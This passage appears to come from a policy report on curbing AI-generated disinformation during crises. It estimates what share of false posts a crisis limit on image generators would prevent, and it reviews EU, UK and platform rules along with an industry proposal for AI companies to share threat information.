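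Governments have an interest in how AI models behave during a crisis, however. In the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Iran's supreme leader posted an AI-generated image of missile strikes that drew over six million views, according to Stockwell's submission. Israel's foreign minister posted the AI video of the strike on Evin prison, which seemed to show only the gates blowing apart, although the real attack killed civilians. An official who can declare a crisis could restrict images that embarrass the government while the government publishes its own. Protests are especially open to this abuse, because the authorities may call them riots and supporters may want to generate images of police actions that no camera recorded.

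Leaving the decision to developers gives a few companies the same power, with less public scrutiny. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. A crisis rule could build on that promise by requiring the developer to publish each limit, the reason for it and when it ends. For chatbots, basing caution on the question is safer than basing it on a declared crisis. A model can detect that its sources are an hour old and disagree, or that none of them is official, without anyone declaring an emergency.

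### How many false posts a limit would prevent

The effect of a limit on generators depends on three shares: how much false content is synthetic, how much of that comes from tools that follow the rule, and how much of what those tools produce the rule catches. Take the 7.33 per cent of misleading posts on X that contained AI content. If 60 per cent of them came from complying tools and the rule caught 70 per cent of those, then

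0.0733 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.031

About 3 per cent of false posts would disappear. The 60 and 70 per cent shares are assumptions, since nobody has measured either. The remaining 40 per cent would come from tools outside the rule, including open-weight models.

The result is very different for an event without pictures. Among the six widely viewed Maduro posts compared earlier, the synthetic ones had about 60 per cent of the views. If 60 per cent of false posts were synthetic, the same rule would prevent 25 per cent of them. Some people whom the tool refuses would post an old clip or use another generator instead, so the table also shows the result if half of them did.

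| Kind of event | Synthetic share of false posts | Prevented if nobody switches | Prevented if half switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts on X, all subjects | 7.33% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| War like that in Iran in 2026, from fact-checks | 25% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Event without pictures | 60% | 25.2% | 12.6% |

The catch rate is the weakest assumption. ChatGPT refused three times in 36 in the front-page test. If complying tools refused as rarely, the best result would fall from 25 to 3 per cent. Starting the limit late would lower the result further. If people made half the synthetic posts before the limit began, it could prevent at most half as many.

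The limit looks more effective when measured by views instead of posts. Stockwell's submission cites an analysis in which xenophobic AI material with violent narratives was three times as likely as non-synthetic content to be viewed during the Southport riots. If every synthetic post on X had three times the views of other false posts, the 7.33 per cent of posts that were synthetic would have 19 per cent of the views, and the limit would prevent about 8 per cent of views. That estimate is probably too high for X as a whole, where AI posts had only 40 per cent more impressions on average.

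A limit on pictures also fails to cover AI-written text. According to EU DisinfoLab's summary, a 2026 report on 24 randomised trials with over 33,000 participants found that people now often consider false AI-written text more credible than truthful information, but are getting better at spotting fake images. If so, blocking pictures would leave the more persuasive kind of AI content unrestricted, though people can also write false rumours without AI.

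These figures support blocking image generation only in certain kinds of crisis. After an attack where people mainly want to know who did it, a block would inconvenience many users and prevent perhaps one false post in 30. It might prevent many more when a president has been taken into custody and not seen since, or when a tsunami has not yet reached the coast, provided that it starts almost at once.

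### Rules for platforms and governments

Article 36 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already lets the European Commission, in a crisis, order very large platforms and search engines to reduce their contribution to a serious threat to public security or public health. Beaty says the possible measures include changing recommendations, promoting official information and working with trusted organisations that report harmful posts. Because the Commission can act only after a board of national regulators recommends it, and an order can last up to three months, the mechanism suits a war or a pandemic better than the first hour after a stabbing.

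Beaty proposes a faster crisis mode for social media feeds. Platforms would slow the spread of posts containing hazard keywords in the affected region, put official alerts at the top of searches, and make users click through a notice before reposting unverified content. These measures would cover typed rumours and recycled clips, which a limit on generators would not. But they would also slow true reports from witnesses, which rescuers sometimes use to find people in a disaster.

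Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose it, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical work. These duties apply all year, whether or not anyone has declared a crisis. They also cover open-source systems, but a person who runs one at home may be able to remove the part that adds the mark.

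In June 2025, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed that certain platforms prepare a plan for crises in which illegal content or content harmful to children surges, and review afterwards how well it worked. Many false claims about an attacker's background are neither illegal nor harmful to children in the legal sense, so the plans could miss much of what circulated after the Southport attack. The Turing researchers have separately asked Ofcom to examine the money behind AI disinformation in its work on fraudulent advertising, because websites have less reason to publish a false name if they earn nothing from it.

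X already withholds revenue for 90 days from anyone who posts AI videos of armed conflict without labelling them. When it announced the rule in March 2026, X said it would find such videos through Community Notes and traces left by AI tools, and that repeat offenders would lose their revenue permanently. A penalty that follows a note comes too late to protect the first viewers, but it may deter the next post. Beaty would suspend payments for any unverified post that spreads rapidly in a crisis, whether or not AI made it. This would also cover old footage, which people can still earn money from under X's rule.

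AI companies could also warn one another. Horton reports a proposal for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, to set up channels for sharing intelligence about threats, alongside formal data-sharing between companies and the government. If one company's tool refused a burst of requests for pictures of the same attack, the company could alert the others before the users tried their tools. A company that detected a fake picture could also share a digital fingerprint of the file, so that other companies' chatbots would recognise the picture when someone asked whether it was real. The channel would need staff around the clock and strict limits on what it revealed about users. Makers of open-weight models would have little to report, because they do not see how people use downloaded copies.
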